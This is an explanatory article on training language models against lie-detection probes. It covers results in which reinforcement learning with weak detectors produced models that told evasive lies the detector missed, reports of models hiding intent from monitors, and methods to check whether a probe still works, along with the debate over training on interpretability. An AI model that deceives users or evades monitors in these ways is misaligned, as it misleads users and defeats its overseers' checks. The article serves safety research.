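A program played the part of both raters. It gave each answer a reward and used the two rewards to decide how often the rater would prefer the lie:

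chance of preferring the lie = e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

| Answer | Reward | Chance of beating the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 2 | 73% |
| Truthful answer | 1 | – |
| Detected lie | −1 | 12% |

These choices provided the preference labels for 58,500 scenarios. The model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, which produced the reference model for the KL penalty. The researchers then trained it with either DPO, the algorithm Wehner and Fritz used with their toxicity probes, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO required a reward model, which the researchers trained on the same labels. They didn't use the detector anywhere else in training.

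### What a random lie earns

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie picked at random earns an average of

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer always earns 1, while a random lie earns 2 − 3t on average, where t is the detector's true positive rate. Telling the truth should therefore earn more whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. If it catches 80%, a random lie earns −0.4 on average.

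The models received only preferences derived from these rewards, but the preferences lead to almost the same threshold. Lies win about 0.73 − 0.61t of the comparisons, which is less than half once t exceeds 38%. Cundy and Gleave give the formula for the average reward but not the two thresholds, which follow from their numbers.

The reinforcement learning results were very different from this prediction. The table shows three trained models, each tested on 100 questions. GPT-4o judged whether their answers were lies, and in a separate check it agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

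| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Average reward of a random lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers, so two of the three trained models became more honest. The model trained with the 57% detector lied almost every time, although a random lie earned much less reward than the truth and lies won only about 38% of the comparisons in its training data. Across all runs, reinforcement learning produced mostly deceptive models when the detector's true positive rate was below about 0.7 to 0.75, twice the rate at which telling the truth should have become the better choice.

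### Why a good average doesn't protect against a learner

The calculation assumes that the model's lies are a random sample of all lies. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because it makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. Suppose half the lies in the data are flat denials, half are evasive half-truths, and the detector is much better at catching the denials.

| Kind of lie | Share caught | Average reward |
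|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | 95% | −0.85 |
| Evasive half-truth | 19% | 1.43 |
| All lies | 57% | 0.29 |

In this invented example, the detector has the same true positive rate as in the experiment. A model that used both kinds of lie equally would earn less reward than an honest one, but a model that used only half-truths would earn more. With these rewards, lying earns more than honesty whenever the model can produce a kind of lie that the detector catches less than a third of the time, no matter how high the detector's average catch rate is.

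The detector's mistakes depended partly on wording. If it had missed lies purely at random, rewording a lie would not have helped it escape detection, and the threshold of one third would be a reasonable guide. In one scenario, a virtual museum shows a company's environmental achievements, which the background facts describe as invented, and a user asks whether anyone has verified them independently. The dataset's deceptive answer, that outside auditors had done so, received a lie score above 0.9999. Cundy and Gleave wrote another lie by hand, using words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately", and it scored only 0.07.

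Models trained by reinforcement learning also produced low-scoring lies. One answer to the museum question said that the exhibit relied on public reports and needed no independent verification. It scored 0.0006. Another answer, which Cundy and Gleave label a partial truth, admitted that nobody had verified the claims but described them as the company's public goals. It scored close to zero. Evasion therefore made some answers less false than the original lies, though they still misled the user.

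Experiments on a different kind of checker support this explanation. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to do arithmetic and added errors to the program that marked their answers. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

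The checker's error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and the model stopped improving too early. Egashira and colleagues then limited the accepted errors to answers that were too high, or to answers that were too low. This halved the range of accepted errors, but training went worse, apparently because all the mistaken rewards now pushed the model in one direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automated checkers and likewise concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

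### Detector accuracy

Even a detector that catches 95% of lies misses some, and each missed lie still gets a higher reward than the truth. A perfect learner would write only lies that the detector misses. The models trained with accurate detectors didn't, probably in part because the reward model had too few missed lies from which to learn what makes a lie undetectable. Of the 58,500 lies in the labelled data, a detector with a true positive rate of 57% misses about 25,000, while one with a rate of 95% misses only about 2,900.

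Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a stronger reward model, which they trained on the rewards instead of the noisy preferences. When the detector caught about 60% of lies, this reward model recognised about 70% of the lies the detector missed. When the detector caught 88%, the reward model recognised only about 35% of the rest, and the figure approached zero as the detector became nearly perfect. The stronger reward model also led to more lying at a given detector true positive rate. This is worrying because developers generally want their reward models to be as accurate as possible.

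The number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole effect. As the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model's recognition of undetected lies rose from 35% to 55%, but the share of lies in the final model's answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's modest improvement could have caused so large a change by itself.

### Exploration

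*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, reports that models trained with DPO lied about half as often on average as models trained with reinforcement learning on the same labelled data. The DPO models never lied in more than 65% of their answers, whereas reinforcement learning with a detector that caught only 35% of lies produced models that lied about 85% of the time.

The likely reason is exploration, or trying out new answers during training. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward model scored them all. If one evasive phrasing scored better than the others, training made it more common, and later answers could build on it. DPO used only the two answers already in the dataset, so the model could learn how often raters preferred lies in general but had little chance to discover a better way of lying. This fits the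 results, in which lying rose gradually under DPO as the detector got worse but jumped suddenly under reinforcement learning.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of exploration. Only reinforcement learning used a separate reward model, whose mistakes the trained model could also exploit, and the two methods used different amounts of training.

### The KL penalty

When the detector caught only about 68% of lies, raising the KL penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from a peak of 95% to about 25%. The coefficient mattered much less when the detector caught about 91%, and it made no significant difference under DPO.

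When the penalty was very weak, the model's answers became nearly identical. They all began with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", followed by a few vague phrases adapted to the question. At the usual coefficient of 0.1, answers were fluent and varied. The penalty seems to have helped by keeping the model close to the reference model's ordinary way of answering, which was fairly honest. If the reference model had usually lied, the same penalty would have preserved the lying.

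A KL penalty also has a theoretical weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not extremely rare. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one useless answer a reward of a million, and the reference model would write that answer once in a trillion attempts. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average reward and only about 0.02 to the KL divergence, without making the model more useful. Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found no sign of heavy tails, so this weakness is more a concern for future rewards than an explanation of current failures.

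### Larger models

Larger models could make the problem better or worse. Their activations separate truth from lies more clearly, which helps the detector, but a larger reward model may also need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

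With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend was clear whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies. It was similar but noisier in a group of Qwen models.

The reward model also mattered. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the more often it scored an undetected lie above an honest answer, the more undetected lies the final model told, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.94 across the models. At lower true positive rates, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, as the researchers had feared.

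Larger reference models lied less to begin with, which seems to have outweighed this effect. In a statistical comparison, how often the reference model lied predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preferences did. The trend therefore partly reflects larger models starting out more honest, and is only partial evidence that they are worse at exploiting a detector. Small models may also contradict the background facts by mistake, which the grader could count as deception. The largest model had only one training run.

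### False alarms and the cost of experts

A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more lies also gets more false alarms. In the basic method, each false alarm wastes an expert's time but does not make lying more attractive.

The method saves the most expert effort when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie and a developer trains a detector on 300 examples. In Cundy and Gleave's data, such a detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers. For 120,000 answers, experts would need to make about 18,000 judgements, including those needed to find the training examples. If they instead reviewed 18,000 answers chosen at random, they would catch only 15% of lies. By the same formula, a lie would earn an average reward of 1.55, more than the truth, compared with −0.4 when experts review the answers the detector flags.

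These savings depend on the detector's training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of lies. On Llama models, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. On Qwen models, the figure rose from 1.9% with DolusChat to between 43% and 67% with the other two. A detector trained on text by other models could also flag more than half of the honest answers that an 8-billion-weight Llama model wrote itself.

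A cheaper version of the method, SOLiD-Defer, stops using experts after the detector's initial training and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. False alarms then penalize honest answers, so training also pushes the model to avoid detection when it tells the truth. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, this version produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, but lying increased again at higher detection rates, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this problem. In their tests, SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as the version with experts, even when the detector flagged up to half of the honest answers.

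### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the kind of data the model will train on. They also recommend methods such as DPO that involve little exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor, kept out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that developers should put more effort into making the detector's training data representative, and should train the detector on the model's own answers if they will fine-tune the model on those answers.

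The 90% figure comes from one dataset, simulated raters and a particular set of rewards, so it isn't a general safety threshold. If raters liked undetected lies more, the model would get more reward for them and might need a better detector to stay honest. Every comparison in the data was between the truth and a lie, whereas most real comparisons are between two honest answers of different quality. The experiments didn't measure answer quality, so they can't show whether honest models also became less useful.

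Some of the conditions that favoured honesty may be hard to maintain in commercial training. Cundy and Gleave started with models that other developers had already trained to be honest. They point out that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties, and that reinforcement learning generally gives better results than DPO, so following their advice would sacrifice some performance. In DolusChat, the background facts always reveal the lie, so a program reading only the text could catch it. A probe would be more valuable where the text contains no such evidence, but neither study tested this case.

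The detector read the original model's activations both when it helped label the data and when the researchers scored the final answers. As with other probes that run on a frozen copy, the results therefore concern changes in the answers, not disguised internal states. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that other researchers have found that fine-tuned models can escape monitors that read their activations. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) report in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that, in a coding task where a detector's score was part of the reward, training could still produce honest models if the KL penalty and the detector penalty were both strong enough.

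## How can a tester tell a real improvement from a changed readout?

The most important check is to measure the behaviour without the probe. If a lie-detection probe's scores fall during training, the tester still has to find out whether the model lies less. Other checks can then show whether the probe still works and whether the feedback caused the change.

The tester also needs to know how good the probe was to begin with. Some probes may detect little more than certain kinds of wording, and many lose accuracy when a developer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated reason. Either fault can produce a misleading result even if nobody has trained the model against the probe.

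### Probes that detect wording

A tester can check whether a probe detects more than wording by comparing it with a classifier that uses only the words. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used a classifier based on word counts, with extra weight for words that are rare in other texts. On answers from Gemma-3-12B, this classifier detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion. The probe scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the classifier. The two may succeed for different reasons, but the Gemma probe's high AUROC is poor evidence that it detects anything beyond the text.

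How a probe compares with a word counter varies between models. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), the probe was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the word counter on one Llama model, but less accurate than it on Falcon-H1R.

A deception probe can also respond to things that often accompany deception rather than to deception itself. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two published deception probes on text in which nobody was trying to deceive anyone, such as a model being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, or translating somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. If a developer rewarded a model for low scores on such a probe, the model might get worse at translating a villain's lines without becoming any more honest.

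A probe's performance can depend heavily on small choices in how it is built and on the data it is tested on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear probes it tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset unlike their training data.

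### From prompted lies to trained ones

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have told to lie. A developer is more likely to worry about a model that learned to lie during training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared detectors on both kinds of lie.

For the prompted lies, the researchers asked 31 open models general-knowledge questions that each model could answer correctly, with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion weights to have hidden behaviours and deny them when asked. This produced 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as making up citations in answers about AI safety. The researchers kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

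The table shows median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary conversations. Random guessing would score 0.5 on either measure.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
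| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three became much worse, partly because of the threshold. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its yes-or-no decisions were almost useless. A published study also appears to have set its threshold incorrectly. When Cooney and colleagues corrected it, the share of lies the study's probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

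Fine-tuning does not explain every failure. The first and third detectors also did badly when the researchers only prompted a model, without fine-tuning it, to hide what it believed about the user's gender, so they seem unsuited to that kind of lie. The second detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

Better training data may solve much of this problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations and tested them on seven of Cooney's hidden behaviours and a new one. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.63, 0.81 and 0.83 for the other three. But the researchers did about as well without a probe, by asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of its two possible replies. Both methods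 had a median AUROC of 0.91.

### Scores that change without any pressure

A monitor's score can change even when the text does not. When Baldelli and colleagues had models repeat sentences that safety monitors flagged, the scores drifted by tens of points over a conversation, whether the feedback was real or random. The researchers attribute the drift to the monitors' reliance on textual patterns, which Boxo, Neelappa and Raval described in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2025), and to the monitors' poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of text. A tester who compared only the first and last scores could have mistaken the drift for an effect of the feedback.

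Fine-tuning creates a similar problem. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in 12 ways. None of the updates used the probes' scores. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least fragile.

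*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on only 256 examples lowered standard probes' performance by 8.1 points.

A drop in a probe's performance after training is weak evidence that the model learned to evade the probe, unless the drop is clearly larger than in a model trained similarly without the probe.

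### An outcome measure independent of the probe

A tester can first compare the model's behaviour before and after the feedback, using a measure that played no part in it. The tester can check arithmetic answers exactly and look up factual claims. For harmfulness or honesty, another language model often acts as the judge, preferably not the one that labelled the probe's training data.

Judges are also imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline cases, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A tester should therefore use the same judge and rules throughout, and should not tell the judge which answers came from the trained model. Having people grade a sample also helps.

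The test questions should be new, because if a model version was chosen for its score on one set of questions, some of its apparent improvement on that set may be luck. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used 100 harmful requests to choose the best version of each model during training, then tested that version on 40 different requests. The second test also included attempts to force compliance, such as writing the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Training reduced harmful compliance under these attacks too, which makes it less likely that the model had learned only to respond differently to ordinary requests.

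Outcome measures can't show why the behaviour improved or whether the probe still works, and they are often unavailable where a probe would be most useful.

### Held-out probes

A held-out probe is used only for testing, not for feedback. If the training probe's scores improve but the held-out probe still flags as many answers as before, the model has probably adapted to the training probe. The tester should first confirm that the held-out probe worked on the original model, since an inaccurate probe's results might differ from the training probe's simply because of its own errors.

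If both probes' scores improve, the behaviour may have improved, or the model may have changed in a way that exploits a weakness both probes share. Wehner and Fritz trained their held-out probes on different comments from the training probes, but all the probes read the same layer and learned from the same toxicity classifier's labels. If that classifier wrongly labelled slang as toxic, every probe could learn the same error. A model that stopped using slang would then score better on every probe without being any less toxic.

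A more independent probe would use different layers, a different design and examples that someone else labelled. Even this may not be enough. Baldelli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McGuinness and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to hide harmless concepts from monitors also learned to evade monitors that were not used in its training.

Detectors can also miss kinds of deception they weren't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detection transferred best between similar lies, such as two ways of pretending to be unable to do something. These detectors were whole language models, but a pair of probes trained on similar lies could also both miss other kinds.

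### Retrained probes and their labels

A tester can retrain the probe to check whether the target property can still be detected in the model's new activations. In Duan's tests, retraining recovered most of the accuracy that probes had lost, so fine-tuning had usually changed how the information was encoded without destroying it. A method that realigned the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels, also repaired all 111 failed probes that needed it. Duan didn't try this on models trained against a probe, where the activations may have changed in ways that are harder to correct.

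If a retrained probe works, a developer can still monitor the model, but its behaviour may not have improved. The model could lie as often as before, with the new probe detecting the lies. If the new probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that this type of probe can't detect. There may also be too few bad answers left to train the probe on.

The tester should take both the lies and the honest answers from the trained model, rather than combine its honest answers with the original model's lies. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes a detector that used numerical summaries of text to find models that were deliberately underperforming. It caught 89% of cases when the examples came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same one, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

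Retraining also requires reliable labels. People can usually recognise an insult by reading it, but to label a false statement as a lie, they need to know what the model believed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need of strategic deception, where a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

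Some apparent deception may be a reflex, as when a model has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Some may be fiction, as in a test where a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story might. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim, so the claim may not be a lie.

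Reviewing labels more carefully helps, but it also shows how uncertain they are. About 25% of the labels in the study by Hopkins and colleagues changed when a more capable model reviewed them with full information about each case. A model's written reasoning can provide clearer evidence, as it did for Cooney and colleagues. But if testers label a statement as a lie only when the reasoning reveals it, they will mislabel every other lie as honest, and the new probe may learn to detect only deception that the model writes about.

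Cooney and colleagues describe this as a circular problem. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes, and finding that evidence is itself a form of lie detection. Their test cases are therefore limited to lies that somebody can detect in at least one way.

Incorrect labels can also make a good probe look bad. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to underperform at maths and deny it. When they added an example of the underperformance to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, in which case its denials weren't lies.

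### Comparison with the frozen copy

A tester can separate changes in a model's words from changes in its activations by running the same answers through the trained model and a frozen copy of the original. Suppose a probe's average lie score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 during training. If the new answers also score 0.2 in the frozen copy, the drop comes from changes in the words. If they still score 0.6 there, it comes from changes in the trained model's activations.

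This comparison doesn't show whether the new words are better. Earlier experiments showed that a model can learn to write repeated refusals or stock phrases that mislead a probe on a frozen copy. The comparison also helps little if the feedback came from a frozen copy, because those scores never depended on the trained model's activations. If the two models give different scores, the tester still has to rule out the ordinary effects of fine-tuning that Duan measured.

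### Random feedback and control runs

For feedback within a conversation, the control is a matching session with random scores. It is combined with the objective difference, which removes effects that don't depend on the model's goal. Sham feedback recorded from another session would look more realistic than random scores, but it is harder to arrange for a model than for a person. Baldelli and colleagues point out that if a model always picks its most probable next word and repeats a fixed sentence, replaying a session's own scores produces an identical session. They could have used scores from another sentence, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary.

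To check an improvement that came from training, a tester can repeat the training with the probe's scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt. The rewards then have the same average and spread but no longer depend on what the probe found in each answer. If the behaviour improves equally in both runs, the probe's information wasn't responsible. If it improves only with the real scores, the information mattered, though the probe could still have measured something, such as politeness, other than its intended target.

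### Side effects

A model can make fewer errors by doing less. If it used to make 40 claims per answer, 10 of them false, and now makes 20, 5 of them false, the number of false claims has halved but the error rate is still 25%. The tester should report both the count and the rate, along with how often the model refuses harmless requests and how many of its answers are coherent and useful.

General benchmarks help but can miss such changes. In the experiments on training against harmfulness probes, the researchers considered only versions of the model that kept at least 95% of the original's performance on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. That rule didn't prevent answers like the fajita recipe, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers.

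### Four possible results

The table below combines an independent outcome measure with the probe's average score, using the numbers from the earlier invented example of insults and polite replies. A tester checks 1,000 answers before and after training. Before training, 40% are bad. Bad answers score 0.9 and good ones 0.1, so the average is 0.42.

| Result | Bad answers | Average score | Likely reading | Next test |
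|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and score improve | 40% → 20% | 0.42 → 0.26 | The model behaves better and the probe still works | Check for side effects, then compare with a control run |
| Only the score improves | 40% → 40% | 0.42 → 0.18 | The probe no longer detects many bad answers | Run the new answers through the frozen copy |
| Only behaviour improves | 40% → 20% | 0.42 → 0.42 | The probe has drifted, or something else improved the behaviour | Measure the probe's AUROC on the new answers and compare with a control run |
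| Neither improves | 40% → 40% | 0.42 → 0.42 | The feedback had no useful effect | Check whether the probe can tell good and bad answers to the same prompt apart |

In the first case, the change in behaviour fully explains the fall in the score. If the score had fallen to 0.15, the scores of individual answers would have to have changed too, and the probe might be starting to fail even though the behaviour had improved.

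In the third case, the average score could stay at 0.42 because good answers now score 0.3 instead of 0.1. A developer who looked only at the score would abandon a method that may have worked. If they looked only at behaviour, they would keep using a probe that now produces more false alarms.

In the second case, bad answers now score only 0.3, and the tester can run them through the frozen copy to help find out why. If they still score about 0.9 in the frozen copy, the model's activations have changed, and a control run can show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have done the same. Retraining the probe might then restore monitoring. If they also score 0.3 in the frozen copy, the model now uses wording that the original probe misses, and the developer needs to add examples of that wording to the probe's training data.

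## Should developers train models on their own readouts?

Developers should not train a model on a readout they depend on to check it, unless they have good reason to think a second check will still work after the training. This still allows plenty of research on small models, where a broken probe harms nobody. Using the method on models that many people rely on is harder to judge, because it depends on how many working monitors the developer has and how much the developer would lose if one failed.

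People debating this publicly often conflate three decisions: whether to study the method, whether to use it on a deployed model, and whether to risk a monitor that nothing else can replace. A good argument against risking such a monitor may not apply to the research.

### The argument against

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the basic objection in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." When developers train against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", he wrote, they get partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

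In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the warning into a prohibition, calling training with interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique" (quoted by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). Supporters of the ban fear that if a developer detects a bad thought and penalises it, the model will end up having the same thought in a form that the detector misses.

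The best-known evidence on this question concerns a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in the reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. Activations may be harder to disguise, because a model can carry out a plan without writing it down, but something in its activations has to produce the behaviour.

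Yudkowsky's sentence gives no proportions, and the conclusion depends on them. For the conclusion to hold, the detector must miss some bad thoughts, as every existing probe does. Training must also be able to move the model from its starting point to those missed thoughts, and this must be easy compared with real improvement. A complete ban also requires that the developer will later need the detector for something more important than training, and that no other tool can do that job.

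Yudkowsky was writing about systems far more capable than people, for which these premises are more plausible than for the small models in most experiments. But he also points out in the same list that knowing a model is planning to kill people does not enable anyone to build a more powerful one that isn't, which is a warning for those who would use interpretability only for detection.

### How easily can a model disguise a feature?

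In July 2026 a contributor to the online debate argued that the danger depends on how far a model can disguise the relevant feature without harming its own thinking, and on how strongly the rest of training favours the behaviour.

Suppose a model resists shutdown because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. The contributor would not expect training against a linear probe to work for long in this case, because the behaviour is useful to the model and the probe measures only one direction in its activations. Training is more likely to work if the readout captures something the model needs in order to think at all, and if the target is a minor bad habit that training can remove early. The contributor added that people who train on probes almost never have a good reason to expect their features to be that robust. This position is therefore close to the ban in practice, though a developer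 could in principle meet its conditions.

A more optimistic argument is that training with an accurate probe will mostly reinforce honesty, because a model's attempts at a task differ far more in whether they cheat than in whether they happen to evade the probe. Suppose the model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts and the probe catches 15 of the cheats. Training would then reinforce the 17 attempts that pass, 16 of which are honest.

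This is a fair description of the first training step, but it leaves out the reward for solving the task. If only four of the 16 honest attempts succeed and the hidden cheat earns the full reward, one in five rewarded attempts is a cheat. If no honest attempt succeeds, only the hidden cheat earns the reward. The proportions also change as training continues, which is how models came to lie in most of their answers when their lie detector was too weak.

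A model gets no direct information about how its thoughts appear to an interpretability tool, so it may not know how to evade a probe deliberately. Similarly, a person in a brain scanner run by a stranger would not know how to think a lie without setting it off. This fits the finding that models could not lower a safety monitor's score when they had to repeat a fixed sentence. But training could make a model evade a probe it knows nothing about, because the training algorithm makes the change.

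Some defenders also argue that a model might have to deceive clumsily before it could deceive well, so a probe that caught the clumsy stage could steer training away from deceptive models altogether. The probe would then not need to work against a skilled deceiver. Nobody has shown that deception develops in this order in large models, and the argument fails if a model can learn to deceive well in some other way, such as from training on ordinary text.

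### The case for research

In early 2026, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended research on these methods. He thinks they might be very helpful for safety and that refusing to find out would be a mistake, but he does not claim that companies should use them on their most advanced models.

His main reason is that some goals are hard to specify through behaviour. A developer may want a model to do the right thing for the right reasons, not only because it has detected a test. The outputs could be identical in both cases, while the activations might differ.

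Nanda also sees no fundamental reason why training on a model's behaviour should be acceptable and training on its internals forbidden, since all training optimises some imperfect proxy for what people want. By current convention, developers may optimise a model's behaviour but not its written reasoning, and few have tried to optimise its activations. He thinks whether they should train on internals depends on facts that researchers can establish.

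One critic replied that training on behaviour is different because it leaves other evidence to check. Developers may still find a problem in the model's reasoning, or in its activations if the reasoning becomes unreliable. If they train on the activations and bad behaviour disappears, it may only have become hidden, and they have no further evidence to check.

This is the strongest reply to Nanda's comparison, but it treats a model's internals as a single source of evidence. Nanda answers that linear probes might break while nonlinear probes, or tools that describe activations in words, keep working. Researchers have only begun to test how far this is true. In the experiments on harmfulness and cheating, new probes usually still worked, but a model trained to evade some monitors has also learned to evade others not used in its training.

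The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. The critic expects companies to use any useful method until somebody shows that it hides bad behaviour, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda thinks it would be fairly easy to show that a method hides bad behaviour, and that outside researchers could do it if a company didn't. But he adds that they would have to show not only that a probe breaks, but also that the method fails at its purpose or that the probe was important.

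Practical difficulty is a weak safeguard against developers using a model's internals in training. Nanda first argued that research carried little immediate risk because using internals this way would be a "massive pain" for companies with highly optimised training systems. Others doubted this. A developer can run the finished answers through the model a second time, apply a probe and add the score to the reward, which one participant estimated would take a few days to implement. Nanda conceded that this would be much easier than he had suggested, though he still expected companies to avoid the extra complexity unless the gain was large.

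Developers already do something similar when they train a model on a reward model's scores. A reward model often computes its score as a linear function of its last layer's activations, which makes it in effect a probe. Years of such training have not visibly ruined interpretability. This is only partly reassuring, because the activations normally belong to a separate network rather than the model being trained, and developers don't rely on the reward model to find out what the trained model is hiding.

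Nanda thinks that training on a model's internals to make it write tidier code, or adapt better to a user's culture, would damage safety monitoring much less than training on them to suppress deception. This is plausible, since a model could learn to hide messy code without learning to hide lies. But it implies that the uses with the greatest benefit for safety may also pose the greatest risk to the tools that safety depends on.

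### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from early 2026, describes a more ambitious use of interpretability than penalising bad scores. The company wants to see what a model would learn from each piece of training data and then decide which of those things it should learn.

In Goodfire's example, a model trains on texts that solve maths problems in the language of a pirate. Ordinary training improves the model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the gradient into parts that correspond to labelled sparse autoencoder features, so that a developer can see both effects. The developer would then keep the maths and reject the pirate talk.

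Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still rewards pirate talk and the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore aims for "not fighting backprop", which means giving the training algorithm an easier way to fit the data than breaking the intervention. Preventative steering follows this principle, because the added vector already supplies the unwanted trait.

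Nanda finds this kind of method less worrying than a simple penalty. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to withstand everything that training can do. But if another solution does nearly as well, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. This requirement is much easier to meet, and his work on concept ablation suggested that methods can sometimes meet it.

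A critic of Goodfire objected that selecting parts of a gradient is safe only if the developer correctly understands all the parts. Otherwise the training pressure moves into parts that are unlabelled or misread. This objection is most serious for behaviour that helps the model earn reward, and less serious for an accidental habit that training would not particularly tend to rebuild.

Goodfire accepts that backpropagating a penalty through a probe can teach a model to fool the probe. It cites its hallucination experiment, in which the reward came from a frozen copy of the model, as evidence that better designs exist. It also accepts that training on interpretability tools could compromise them as an independent check, and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, would guide training, while slower tools that need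 more compute, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model's internals, would test the result.

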